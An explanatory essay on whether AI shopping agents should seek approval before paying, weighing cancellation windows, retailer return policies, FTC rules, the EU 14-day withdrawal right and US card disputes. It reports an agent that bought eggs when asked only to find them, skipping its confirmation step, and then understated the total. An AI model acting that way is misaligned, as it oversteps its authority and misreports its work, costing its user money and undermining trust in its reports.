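# Reversibility and consumer recourse as a test for when shopping agents should ask before buying

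## What does it mean to say that a purchase can be undone?

A shopping agent is an AI system that carries out the steps of a purchase for a user through a web browser, an app or a payment interface. It searches, compares, fills the basket and, if its developer allows it, pays. Developers have to decide which of these steps need the user's approval. One proposed test is whether the user could undo the step afterwards. Under that test, an agent might order a coat with free returns on its own but would ask before buying a non-refundable ticket. How well the test works depends on what buyers get back through cancellations, returns, refunds and card disputes.

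An early mistake by a shopping agent cost its user $31.43. In February 2025 the Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried out Operator, an agent OpenAI had released the month before, and described the result in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). He told Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop would deliver, and gave it his address. It needed his logins for grocery delivery services to search, and those accounts held his saved credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator instead switched to Instacart, another delivery service. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

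The eggs cost $13.19. The other $18.24 went on delivery ($7.99), service fees ($4), a tip ($3), a priority fee ($3) and a bag (25 cents). Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which were supposed to make it ask before any purchase, and that the company was working on "stricter confirmation requirements". The eggs arrived, and Fowler mentions no refund. The OpenAI statement he quotes doesn't offer one.

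Fowler had asked Operator to find eggs, not to buy them. A generous refund policy would have made the mistake cheaper, but it wouldn't have given Operator permission to buy. Whether a purchase can be undone matters only once the user has authorized the agent to make purchases.

### From request to payment

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) explains that Operator used a website much as a person does, by looking at the page and then typing, clicking and scrolling. Its safety document, *Operator System Card* (2025), breaks the task of buying shoes into searching for them, going to the retailer's checkout page and completing the purchase. Only the last step moves money, but the earlier steps settle the item, the seller, the delivery speed and the tip. Some newer products handle payment differently. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, gives the agent a payment token instead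 of the user's card details, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

A confirmation is a pause in which the agent shows the user a proposed step and waits for approval. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained Operator's built-in instructions, and Simon Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces part of them. They required Operator to ask before the final step of any task with "external side effects", such as submitting a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart. OpenAI tested this on 607 tasks and reported that Operator asked, on average, in 92% of the cases that called for a confirmation. Fowler's egg purchase is an example, outside those tests, of Operator failing to ask. OpenAI later gave a newer Operator model extra training on when to ask, and in July 2025 it made Operator part of ChatGPT.

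*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) offers decent evidence against making users check an agent's work at every step, and against having them check only at the end. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks that included filling an online cart with pizza ingredients. Seven disliked checking only at the end, when a single early error could have spoiled everything after it, but one participant said that someone who has to check every step might as well do the job. The researchers then built a model that spaces out the checks to save time, and tested it on 48 people. Of these, 39 preferred the intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and the tasks took 13.54% less time. However, the model measures an error by the time it takes to fix it and redo the work. This suits a spreadsheet better than a payment, because redoing the work doesn't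 bring the money back.

Too many questions can also make people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on people's files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompting because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. This is usually called approval fatigue. It's a strong reason not to ask about every click, but a much weaker reason not to ask about payment, since a typical order has only one payment. A household would have to hand over a lot of its shopping to an agent before payment prompts became that numerous.

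### Four things that "reversible" can mean

In OpenAI's launch video for Operator, the agent pauses before booking a restaurant table. A presenter calls the step "sort of irreversible" and then adds that of course you can cancel a reservation, according to GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator*. Both remarks can be reasonable because people use "irreversible" to mean at least four different things, which the example of the eggs helps distinguish.

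One way to undo a purchase is to stop the order before the seller sends it out. Instacart says on a help page for its grocery service that customers can cancel for free until a shopper (the person who collects the groceries) accepts the order. After that, cancelling may cost $15. If the same terms applied in February 2025, Fowler had an unknown number of minutes, probably fewer because of the priority fee, to cancel for a full refund. After that, he risked losing nearly half the bill.

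Another way to undo a purchase is to return the goods. Instacart's customers can take an item back to the shop, but the shop's return policy applies, and a shop may well refuse eggs that have already been delivered.

Getting the money back is separate from returning the goods. A seller can refund a customer and let them keep the goods, or accept the goods and refund only part of what the customer paid. If a shop had taken Fowler's eggs back at full price, he would have recovered $13.19, but not the $18.24 in fees and tip, which had paid for work that people had already done.

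In the most demanding sense, a purchase is undone only if the buyer is left no worse off. Even with a refund of all $31.43, Fowler would have lost the time it took to get it. Sometimes the time matters more than the money. If an agent orders the wrong shoes for a wedding and they arrive the day before, a full refund the following week is little help to the guest. OpenAI recognised this kind of loss when it wrote that a wrong purchase may cost the user money or "at least" take some time to undo.

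Three words help to keep these apart. A purchase is reversible if the buyer can get back to where they were with nothing lost. TinyFish, a company that sells AI agents for the web, gives the example of a $4,000 hotel booking with free cancellation until Thursday. If the guest cancels on Tuesday, the money comes back and the hotel can let the room to someone else. (Strictly, the guest has still spent a minute cancelling. For everyday purposes that counts as nothing.)

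A purchase is compensable if the buyer can't reverse it exactly but can make up for it with a further step at a known, limited cost. Shoes in the wrong size are compensable when the shop will refund them and the buyer pays a few dollars for return shipping. Researchers make much the same distinction for agents' actions in general. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines it formally, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) warns that a compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

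A purchase is final if the buyer has no right to a refund after changing their mind or making a mistake. A birthday cake for tomorrow is one example. According to Instacart, customers can't cancel cakes inside the retailer's cutoff, typically 24 to 48 hours before the scheduled time. They can still contact support, but they aren't entitled to a refund for these reasons. Even though the sale is final, the buyer may well have a claim against the seller if the cake arrives squashed or doesn't arrive.

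The same purchase can be reversible at first, then compensable, then final. Under Instacart's terms, an order for eggs is reversible until a shopper accepts it and compensable, for about $15, while the shopper is at work. Once the eggs are on the doorstep, the order is close to final. A statement that a purchase can be undone should therefore specify until when and at what price.

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested the model behind Operator on 100 tasks of the sort it expected from users. It counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. OpenAI judged that users could easily reverse eight of them within a few minutes, and that the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. Those five included an email to the wrong person and a wrong item in a food delivery order. The sample is small, but it shows that an ordinary, cheap purchase can fall into the more serious group.

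### Who decides whether the money comes back

Recourse is any way for a buyer to get money back after paying. There are four main kinds, and different people control each one.

Cancellation stops an order before the seller has fulfilled it, and the seller usually decides how long the buyer has and what it costs. In a return, the buyer sends the goods back for a refund, again mostly on the seller's terms. The right of withdrawal lets consumers in the EU leave most distance contracts, such as online orders, within 14 days without giving a reason. The law sets these terms, so a seller can't refuse just because its own policy is stricter. In a card dispute, the cardholder asks the bank to reverse the payment. The bank judges the claim first, and if it pursues the money through the card network as a chargeback, the network's rules govern the outcome.

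A card dispute doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill, but it looks like a poor fallback when an agent makes a mistake. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, banks tend to treat an agent like someone the user lent a card to, so a wrong purchase still counts as authorized. The article names American Express as the only card provider with protection against incorrect AI purchases. Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, told Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, that Visa would keep asking whether the consumer really intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He conceded that things might change where both had done their part and "something happened in the middle", which is where the agent acts. TinyFish points out that no dispute category covers a product that works and matches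 its description but wasn't the best choice.

### Buy first or ask first

One camp holds that most purchases can be undone, so an agent may buy first and report afterwards. TinyFish makes the best case for the premise, though its essay doesn't go as far as that rule. It argues that price is the wrong measure of risk. In the US, someone who books a flight directly with an airline more than a week before departure can cancel within 24 hours without penalty, whatever the fare. Most physical goods can be returned for weeks. But a four-dollar automated message that confirms something to the wrong supplier can't be taken back. On this view, developers who require human approval for every payment are guarding against the wrong risk, and they give up much of the convenience that people wanted from an agent.

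The payments industry reaches a similar conclusion, though its argument rests more on trust and habit than on refunds. In Forestell's example, a customer asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150, and the agent finds a pair and buys it. Visa plans spending limits, approved merchants and required approval steps, and expects people to approve most purchases at first. But after a thousand approvals, Forestell suggested to Ortutay and Sweet, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" Much of the argument's appeal comes from examples like headphones, which a buyer can usually return.

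The other camp holds that payment always needs approval, and some research supports this view. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies both payment execution and wire transfers as irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) does the same for completed financial settlements and warns against giving users the illusion that they can undo everything. These labels are too coarse to decide the question for shopping, because a bank that wires money to the wrong company has a much worse problem than a person who buys the wrong shoes from a shop that accepts returns.

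The better argument for asking is practical. Checking a purchase takes seconds because the item, the seller and the full price are all on one screen at checkout, while returning it can take a trip to the post office. Steele reports that ChatGPT Wallet users review the items and the total, pick a card and approve with a face or fingerprint scan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company requires a security check for every purchase, even though eligible disputes keep their existing card protections. OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time, so it may not stay this cautious.

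Buying first also relies on the user finding out in time. For the eggs, Operator would have had to report the purchase promptly, with the right total, while Fowler could still cancel for free. The total it reported was $11.75 too low, and Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit card app.

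## How long can an order be cancelled or returned under the seller's own terms?

The cancellation window is how long a buyer has to cancel an order under the seller's terms or a legal rule. It is usually longer for a lamp or a pair of headphones than for groceries, because a warehouse worker has to find the item, pack it and hand it to a carrier.

### From payment to the doorstep

When an agent places an order, the buyer's bank first authorizes the payment, meaning it approves the amount and usually sets it aside. Many sellers collect the money only when they ship. Cancelling before the order ships is about as close as a buyer can get to a true reversal, because the goods haven't moved and the seller may not have charged the card.

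According to Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders*, US customers can cancel items that Amazon ships until those items enter "the shipping process". Amazon doesn't state this limit in hours, so an agent has to check the order's status because it can't calculate the deadline from the time of the order.

Different rules apply when independent sellers on Amazon ship their own goods. US customers can typically cancel these orders within one business day, but they need the seller's approval once the seller has started fulfilling the order. In the UK, Amazon's *Order cancellations* gives buyers 30 minutes to cancel, after which they can only send the seller a request, which the seller can refuse.

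After dispatch, US customers can refuse an Amazon parcel at the door or send it back. The UK edition of Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders* lets customers cancel a delivery that is already in transit if Amazon is delivering the parcel itself. Once customers have accepted the goods, they have to return them to undo the purchase, and the return period normally runs from delivery.

Fast delivery leaves less time to cancel. Amazon is rolling out 30-minute delivery for thousands of groceries and essentials, so a user who doesn't check their phone for half an hour could miss every chance to cancel before the order arrives.

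### What federal law adds

US federal law gives people no general right to return goods bought online because they changed their minds. Two rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can appear to give that right.

The Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers until midnight of the third business day to cancel certain sales for a full refund, without giving a reason. The FTC says it applies to sales at the buyer's home, workplace or dormitory, and at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room or fairground. The sale must be at least $25 at home or $130 at a temporary location. The rule excludes sales made entirely online, by mail or by telephone, so it covers almost nothing a shopping agent buys.

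The other rule, the Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule, does cover internet orders, but it deals with late shipment. A seller must have good reason to expect to ship by the date it advertises, or within 30 days if it gives no date. If it can't, it has to offer the buyer a choice between waiting and cancelling. A buyer who cancels gets back everything paid for the unshipped goods, including shipping charges if nothing in the order has shipped. The FTC doesn't let the seller substitute store credit, and the seller normally has seven working days to send the refund.

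When the seller's first delay notice gives a new date no more than 30 days later, the seller may treat silence as consent to the delay. An agent that places the order but doesn't watch the inbox could therefore miss the user's chance to cancel. If the delay is longer or unknown and the user doesn't respond, the order generally lapses unless the seller ships within 30 days of the original date.

The rule also bars sellers from substituting materially different goods unless the buyer agreed beforehand. This helps if the agent orders a black coat and the shop ships a blue one, but not if the agent orders the blue one by mistake and it arrives on time. The rule doesn't cover services, seeds and growing plants, or magazine subscriptions after the first issue.

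If a shopping agent buys the wrong thing, consumers in the EU can usually use the 14-day right of withdrawal, but Americans depend mostly on the seller's own terms.

### What three large retailers promise

Large US retailers promise much more than federal law requires. The table compares Amazon's main terms with those in Best Buy's *Returns and Exchanges* (in force since January 16, 2026) and Walmart's *Free Returns*.

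| | Amazon | Best Buy | Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most goods | 30 days | 15 days; 60 for Plus and Total members | 90 days; 30 from most marketplace sellers |
| Shorter periods | 15 days for new Apple products | 14 days for most phones and other devices that need activation | 14 days for most phones; 2 days for major appliances |
| Examples of goods it won't take back | Perishables, customized products, trading card games | Gift cards, custom orders, electric bikes | Medicines, weapons, diabetes monitors |
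| Refund to a credit card | 3–5 business days after Amazon issues it | 7–10 business days to process a mailed return, then up to 10 days | Within 10 business days |

The same kind of product can be returnable at one shop but not at another. Walmart gives buyers 30 days to return an electric bike, while Best Buy won't take one back. An agent that compares only prices could therefore choose a shop that doesn't accept returns to save the user ten dollars.

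Opening a product can also rule out a return or refund. Best Buy won't take back opened LEGO sets, ink or batteries, and it exchanges opened films and video games only for an identical copy. Amazon may charge a restocking fee of 100% on opened software, video games and board games, so a customer who returns one may get no money back.

Return windows can also change with the season. For the 2025 holiday season, Amazon let customers return most items bought between November 1 and December 31 until January 31, 2026. An agent that assumed a 30-day window would have been wrong about most purchases in those two months, though the mistake would have been harmless because the actual window was longer.

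Amazon also gives customers seven days to undo an accidental purchase of a Kindle book they haven't read or a song bought through Alexa, its voice assistant. A shopping agent might make similar mistakes, but this allowance covers only a few cheap digital goods.

### Auto Buy: cancel afterwards instead of approving

One Amazon feature gives customers time to cancel a purchase instead of asking them to approve it at payment. Late in 2025, Amazon added automatic buying to its shopping assistant, then called Rufus and now Alexa for Shopping. A member of Prime, Amazon's paid subscription, can ask it to buy a pair of headphones when the price falls by 30%. The assistant then places the order using the customer's default card and address and sends a notification. The customer can cancel for free within the next 24 hours.

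In a test of the feature described in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, the reporter had to confirm the pricing details and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy". The fine print said that users "have 24 hours to cancel before it ships". This is a firmer promise than Amazon's ordinary terms, under which an item might enter the shipping process much sooner. Techlicious found the same 24-hour period in the Auto Buy FAQ after the name changed to Alexa for Shopping. Amazon was still promoting the feature in November 2026.

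Auto Buy users consent in advance by choosing the product and the price, so the assistant can't easily buy the wrong thing. But requests stay active for six months, and by the time the order is placed the user may no longer want the product. Modern Retail raises the case of a shopper who set up a request for garden tools months ago and has since forgotten it. That shopper has 24 hours to notice a message and cancel the order. After that, the tools can probably still be returned within 30 days of delivery. For an item on Amazon's final-sale list, the 24 hours would be the only chance to undo the purchase.

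Amazon is more careful when its assistant helps choose what to buy. Another feature, Scheduled Actions, can research snacks or pet food and add them to the cart every month, but it leaves the user to review the items and check out. Amazon seems to rely on later cancellation only when the user has already named the exact item and price, a much narrower policy than letting an agent buy anything returnable.

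### Can the agent undo what it did?

A return policy is less useful if the agent can complete the purchase but the user has to reverse it. The design agency Ergomania gives the example of an agent that buys an office chair for under €300 with a single-use card number. The chair arrives broken, but the agent can't get past the shop's captcha. It can't open the order history because nobody created an account, and the shop's returns system can't accept an agent's credentials. The user has to phone customer service and explain a purchase made with a card they never held.

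The example is invented, and Ergomania doesn't say how often this happens, but its explanation is convincing. Payment companies have built ways for an agent to show at checkout what it may buy, while return systems are still designed for a human buyer who can log in and find the order. No common standard lets an agent identify itself again after the sale to request a refund.

The retailers' own procedures fit this account. Best Buy customers have to log in to print a prepaid return label, and without proof of purchase they get store credit at best. Amazon may ask for government-issued photo identification before it decides on a refund. An agent working in the user's account would get past the login, but few people would want it to hold a copy of their passport.

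Some shops also block outside agents entirely. PPC Land reports that Amazon blocked AI bots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Huawei in August 2025, and Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) still listed Amazon among the sites that block them in November 2026. A blocked agent usually can't buy from the shop, so the block matters most when the purchase was made through another channel or before the block began.

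Amazon's own assistant doesn't have this obstacle. It can help with cancellations and returns, and Alexa+, the newer version of the voice assistant, accepts the spoken command "Cancel my order", according to Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+*. So two agents could buy the same kettle on the same terms, but only one might be able to cancel the order.

Even with that agent, a person still has to take the item back. Amazon customers can drop off most items free at more than 8,000 places, often without a box or label, and Walmart accepts returns at the kerb.

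### What a "full refund" leaves out

Even when a shop accepts a return, the size of the refund depends on the item and on how quickly the buyer acts.

Restocking fees are the easiest to see in advance. Best Buy charges $45 for an opened phone and 15% for opened cameras, drones and projectors, except in eight states and anywhere else the law forbids such fees. If an agent buys the wrong $600 camera and the user opens the box, returning it would cost the user $90. Amazon may charge up to 50% of the price for an item that comes back damaged, used or with parts missing. If the customer drops the item off after the return deadline, the fee can be 20% of the price, or the full price if the return is more than 30 days late.

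Postage is free for most returns to these shops, but Amazon may charge for heavy items and for customers with "an unusually high return rate". An agent that bought first and returned its mistakes across a household's shopping could raise the return rate enough for the household to lose free returns. Amazon also reserves the right to restrict the service for customers who abuse it.

Sellers sometimes give refunds in a different form. Best Buy gives store credit for gifts returned in a shop, and it issues a new gift card for any part of the price paid by gift card.

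Buyers also have to wait for the refund. At Best Buy, processing by the store and the bank can take more than three weeks after a mailed return arrives. Amazon's terms allow up to 30 days to receive and process a return, and a refund to a prepaid card can take another 30. This is a nuisance for a buyer with money to spare, but if an agent has spent the rent money, a refund in two months may come too late to prevent the harm.

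A refund doesn't compensate the user for the time spent getting it. Elliott (2026), in *Help! Amazon said "yes" to a $179 refund—and then it said "no"*, describes a man who bought $179 shoes from an independent seller on Amazon and couldn't wear them after an ankle injury a few months later. Customer service representatives gave him conflicting advice over several chats, until one promised in writing that the money would arrive within 24 to 48 hours. It didn't, and Amazon then refused the refund because the return window had closed. He got his $179, plus a $50 credit, only after Elliott, a consumer columnist, contacted the company. The case suggests that a shopping agent shouldn't report a refund as complete until the money has reached the account. It doesn't suggest that Amazon turns down valid returns, because the man had no right to a refund under the return policy.

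## What does the EU's 14-day right of withdrawal give back?

For the first two weeks, consumers in the EU have a right of withdrawal that doesn't depend on a shop's return policy. It comes from the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive, which member states have written into national law. Shops can offer more than the directive requires, but not less.

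The right of withdrawal suits an agent's mistakes well because the buyer doesn't have to give a reason. If an agent orders the wrong coat, the user doesn't have to prove to the shop that the agent misread a clear request.

The right covers only purchases from businesses by people shopping for private purposes. It doesn't help a user whose agent buys a second-hand bike from a private seller, or a desk for the user's company. Online marketplaces have to state before the sale whether a seller has declared itself a business, so an agent can check. The right also excludes flights, hotel bookings for fixed dates and made-to-order goods, among other purchases.

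### How long the buyer has

For goods, the withdrawal period ends 14 days after the buyer, or someone the buyer has named, takes physical possession. The buyer can also withdraw before the parcel arrives. If a shop delivers one order in several parcels, the 14 days run from the last parcel. For regular deliveries, such as a monthly box of coffee, they run from the first delivery.

The EU's 14-day withdrawal period for goods starts when the buyer receives them, which helps a user who wasn't watching when the agent bought something. Amazon's 30-minute cancellation window in the UK, by comparison, starts when the order is placed.

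The right of withdrawal protects users less well when they buy services, because the 14 days run from the day of the contract. If an agent signs the user up for online tutoring on 1 March, the period ends on 15 March even if the user hasn't noticed, and no parcel arrives to alert them. A developer who relies on this right for services therefore needs the agent to report each sign-up promptly. The same applies to downloads and other digital content, where the buyer may also have agreed to give up the right in return for immediate access.

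If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about the right, the withdrawal period ends 12 months later than it otherwise would. If the seller supplies the information during those 12 months, the period ends 14 days after the buyer receives it.

A shopping agent complicates this rule a little, because the seller has to give the information before the sale, when the agent may be the only one that reads the page. The 2011 directive has no provision on whether that counts as informing the consumer. This may not matter often, because the seller must also confirm the contract by delivery in a form the buyer can keep, such as an email. That confirmation has to include the withdrawal information unless the buyer already has it in lasting form. But the seller has to prove that it informed the consumer, which could be harder if the email goes to an inbox that only the agent opens.

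### What the seller refunds

To withdraw, the buyer sends the seller a standard form or any other clear statement. An email is enough if the buyer sends it before the period ends. Posting the goods back without a message is risky because the buyer must be able to prove that they told the seller.

The buyer then has 14 days to send the goods back. The seller must refund the money within 14 days of hearing of the withdrawal, but can wait until the goods arrive or the buyer shows proof of postage, whichever comes first.

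Suppose a user asks an agent for a black coat, and on 1 March it orders a navy one for €120. It picks express delivery for €12, although the shop's standard delivery costs €5. The coat arrives on 4 March, so the user can withdraw until 18 March. They email the shop on 10 March to say they are withdrawing, post the coat back the next day for €6 and send the shop the postage receipt. The refund is due by 24 March.

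| | User pays | Shop refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | €120 | €120 |
| Express delivery | €12 | €5 |
| Return postage | €6 | €0 |
| Total | €138 | €125 |

The mistake costs the user €13 and a trip to the post office. The purchase was compensable, in other words, but not fully reversible.

More than half of that loss comes from the agent's choice of delivery. If the consumer has "expressly opted" for a more expensive delivery than the seller's cheapest standard option, the seller only has to refund the price of the standard one. A user who never mentioned delivery could argue that they hadn't expressly opted for anything. The shop would answer that the agent selected express delivery on the user's behalf, and it's hard to say who would win. An agent can avoid this dispute by choosing standard delivery unless the user asks for something faster, which would cut the loss here to €6.

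The buyer pays for return postage unless the seller has offered to pay it or failed to tell the buyer about this charge. For goods too bulky to post, such as a sofa, the seller must state the cost of return in advance, or at least an estimated maximum, so an agent can look for that figure before it pays. If the seller hasn't given one, the seller pays for the return.

The shop can also reduce the refund if the buyer handles the goods more than necessary to check what they are and how they work. Trying the coat on at home should be fine, but wearing it to a wedding wouldn't be. If the wear reduced the coat's value by €40, the shop could keep €40, and the user's total loss would rise to €53. A shop that never told the buyer about the right of withdrawal can't deduct anything for wear. The deduction has to reflect an actual loss in value from excessive handling, so a flat restocking fee like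 Best Buy's would be hard to justify in the EU.

The seller must refund the buyer by the same means of payment unless the buyer expressly agrees to something else, so the seller can't impose store credit. This could complicate the refund if the agent paid with a single-use card number that the user never held.

The buyer can usually recover the cost of extras the agent added, too. A protection plan sold with the coat ends automatically when the buyer withdraws from the main purchase. If the agent fails to untick a pre-ticked box for a paid extra, the buyer can reclaim that payment even if they keep the coat, under a rule that anticipates people making the same mistake.

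With services, the buyer may have to pay for what they've already received. Suppose the agent books ten hours of tutoring for €300 and asks for the lessons to start at once. If the user withdraws after two hours, they owe €60 and get €240 back. They owe nothing if the seller never obtained an express request to start early, or didn't explain the right to withdraw and the duty to pay. So an agent that accepts an early start may be giving up part of the user's refund. Once the tutor has taught all ten hours, the user can no longer withdraw, provided they agreed to this beforehand.

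### The withdrawal button

Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function, usually a button, wherever the right of withdrawal applies. The duty comes from the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (2023). According to *The online withdrawal button* (2026), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, the function must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. It must also be prominent, easy to reach and available throughout the withdrawal period.

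The buyer gives or confirms their name and the details that identify the contract. A buyer who has already logged in shouldn't have to identify themselves again. The buyer then presses a second button, labelled "confirm withdrawal", as Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* explains. The seller must promptly send an acknowledgement in a form the buyer can keep.

The withdrawal button makes the right easier to use but does not expand it. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* notes that the list of exceptions stays the same. Buyers can still withdraw by form or email, according to *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* by ECC Finland. ECC Finland is the Finnish branch of an EU network that advises shoppers.

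Pressing the withdrawal button for the user ought to be one of the technically easier jobs for an agent on a shop's website, because the labels are prescribed and there are only two steps. Having an agent do it could also remove some of the obstacles in Ergomania's office-chair example. A recital, or explanatory passage, in the European Union's 2023 directive says that withdrawing shouldn't be more burdensome than buying. A shop that lets an agent check out as a guest but requires an account to withdraw would seem to go against that. However, recitals guide the reading of a directive but don't bind shops on their own, so a shop might still try to defend putting a captcha in front of the button.

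The legal position is less clear because the 2011 and 2023 texts both refer to a statement by "the consumer". If the user told the agent to withdraw, the agent is passing on the user's decision, and a court seems unlikely to treat the click as invalid. A withdrawal the agent makes on its own initiative has a weaker legal basis. The second button is meant to prevent accidental withdrawals, which it can't do if the agent presses both buttons within a second. It would be sensible for the agent to show the user what it's about to undo before pressing the second button, since the coat might be sold out if the user later wants it back.

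An agent also needs to know whether the withdrawal button can cancel part of an order. The 2023 directive's recitals allow sellers to offer this for orders with several items but don't require it, so the button may cover only the whole order. If only one item out of five is wrong, the user could then write to the shop and ask to return that item.

Agents can't count on finding the button everywhere yet. Lexgo reported that Belgium had missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, while France and Germany had met it and set fines of up to €75,000 in France and 4% of annual turnover in Germany. According to the law firm Freshfields, the German rules also apply to sellers based outside Germany if German law governs their consumer contracts. Email is the best fallback, because an agent can send a clear statement with the order number and keep a copy as proof.

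The amended text on EU Monitor now requires sellers to tell buyers that the withdrawal button exists and where to find it. Missing information about withdrawal extends the withdrawal period by 12 months. Read literally, the two rules would give a buyer the extra year even if the seller left out only the button's location. That would be harsh on sellers, and courts may not go so far.

### Does the right survive when an agent placed the order?

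The 14-day right of withdrawal should apply when an AI agent places an order for a consumer, judging by the wording of the European Union's 2011 directive. The directive defines a consumer as a person acting for private purposes, and a distance contract as one that a consumer and a trader conclude without meeting, through an organised scheme for distance sales. Neither definition requires the consumer to place the order personally, and the list of exceptions doesn't include automated purchases. The directive does exclude contracts concluded through vending machines and automated shops, but the seller operates those machines. If a shop's terms declared all purchases by AI agents final, they wouldn't bind a consumer who otherwise had the right to withdraw.

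Consumers probably keep their right of withdrawal when software orders for them. Someone who asks a friend to order a coat is still the buyer if the contract is in their name, and it would be odd if they lost their rights by asking software instead. The shop could argue that the definition of a trader includes someone who acts through another person, while the definition of a consumer has no such phrase, but this is a weak argument.

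The harder problem is whether there is a contract to withdraw from at all. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchasing decision. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, wants lawmakers to clarify when contracts made through AI agents are valid. The 2011 directive doesn't settle this, because it leaves the formation and validity of contracts to national law.

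This uncertainty about whether the contract is valid may matter less to a user who just wants their money back. They can withdraw from a valid contract, and the shop can't hold them to an invalid one, though national law then decides how each side gets back what it handed over. A user who notices the mistake within 14 days would do well to send a withdrawal statement anyway, so that they don't lose the easy remedy while arguing about validity.

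The order button raises a similar question. Before an online sale, the seller must ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, and any button must be labelled to make that obligation clear. If the seller doesn't comply, the consumer isn't bound. Busch considers it unresolved whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for the user. Sellers have more reason than buyers to want an answer, because if an agent can't, some purchases by agents wouldn't bind the user, and the shop might have no claim to the €7 for express delivery either.

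Busch also warns that consumer rules designed for people at screens become "structurally impossible" to follow when agents deal with shops through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. That seems too strong for withdrawal, because a shop that takes an agent's order through an API can still send the buyer a link to a withdrawal page, and the 2023 directive's recitals suggest such links. Still, a button is awkward for software to use. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) summarises an earlier paper in which Busch asked for standard APIs for purchases, cancellations and withdrawals, with signals to record the consumer's consent. An agent could then undo a purchase through the same channel it used to buy.

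The 14-day right of withdrawal is worth keeping when an agent does the buying, because the agent can't feel a coat's cloth or see how it hangs on the user, and it may have misunderstood what the user wanted. One could argue that people with agents need less protection. Busch notes that disclosure rules reflect the limits of human attention, which agents don't share. An agent can read every line of a product page and several hundred reviews before it buys.

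After withdrawing from the purchase, the user in the coat example is still €13 short and may think the agent's developer should cover it. Busch finds that existing rules offer little guidance on how consumers, agent providers and sellers should share the cost when an agent buys the wrong product. Few people would go to court over €13, so the user will probably bear the loss unless the developer promises to cover it.

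### Proposed changes and the UK

In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a directive to simplify consumer protection rules, COM(2026) 1110, in a package with the Digital Fairness Act, a proposed regulation on unfair commercial practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the simplification directive would amend the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive again and would also change the EU's ePrivacy rules.

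For now, the proposal changes nothing for buyers. According to the blog, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions on the package. Once they agree on a text, national governments normally get time to write a directive into national law. Shops had about two and a half years to comply with the withdrawal button requirement after the directive was adopted in November 2023. Developers can build on the current refund rules but will probably need to revisit them.

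In the UK, the basic period is also 14 days, because the country put the 2011 directive into its own law while it was a member of the EU. The UK's official legislation website keeps a copy of the EU provision, *Article 9 Right of withdrawal*, and has applied no amendments to it since the end of 2020. The withdrawal button came later, in a 2023 directive that doesn't bind the UK, so an agent that buys from a British shop under UK law should be ready to withdraw by email or through the shop's own returns page.

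## Can a card dispute reverse an agent's mistake in the United States?

Americans have no general right to withdraw from an online purchase, so a buyer who can't get a refund from the shop may turn to the bank. Banks generally have to refund a cardholder when a thief has used the card, but rarely when the cardholder's own agent bought the wrong thing, because US law mostly treats that purchase as the cardholder's responsibility.

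### Three sets of rules

Two federal rules cover card disputes, Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both with an official commentary. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks also have private rules for deciding whether the cardholder's bank or the seller's side pays for a disputed purchase.

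Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a credit card purchase is unauthorized if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The cardholder then owes the issuer (the bank behind the card) no more than $50, and usually nothing if the purchase was made online. The rule's commentary doesn't let an issuer charge the cardholder when someone without authority places an internet order using only the details printed on the card, because the issuer has provided no way to identify the person ordering. Payment methods that check a face or fingerprint could conceivably make cardholders liable for up to $50 again.

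An issuer that wants the cardholder to pay has to investigate first. It might compare the purchase with the cardholder's earlier ones, or check where the goods went. These checks are better at spotting theft than agents' mistakes. If an agent orders the wrong coat from the user's favourite shop and has it sent to the user's home, the order looks normal. If the issuer sues to collect, it bears the burden of proof, according to the statute's text on OpenJurist.

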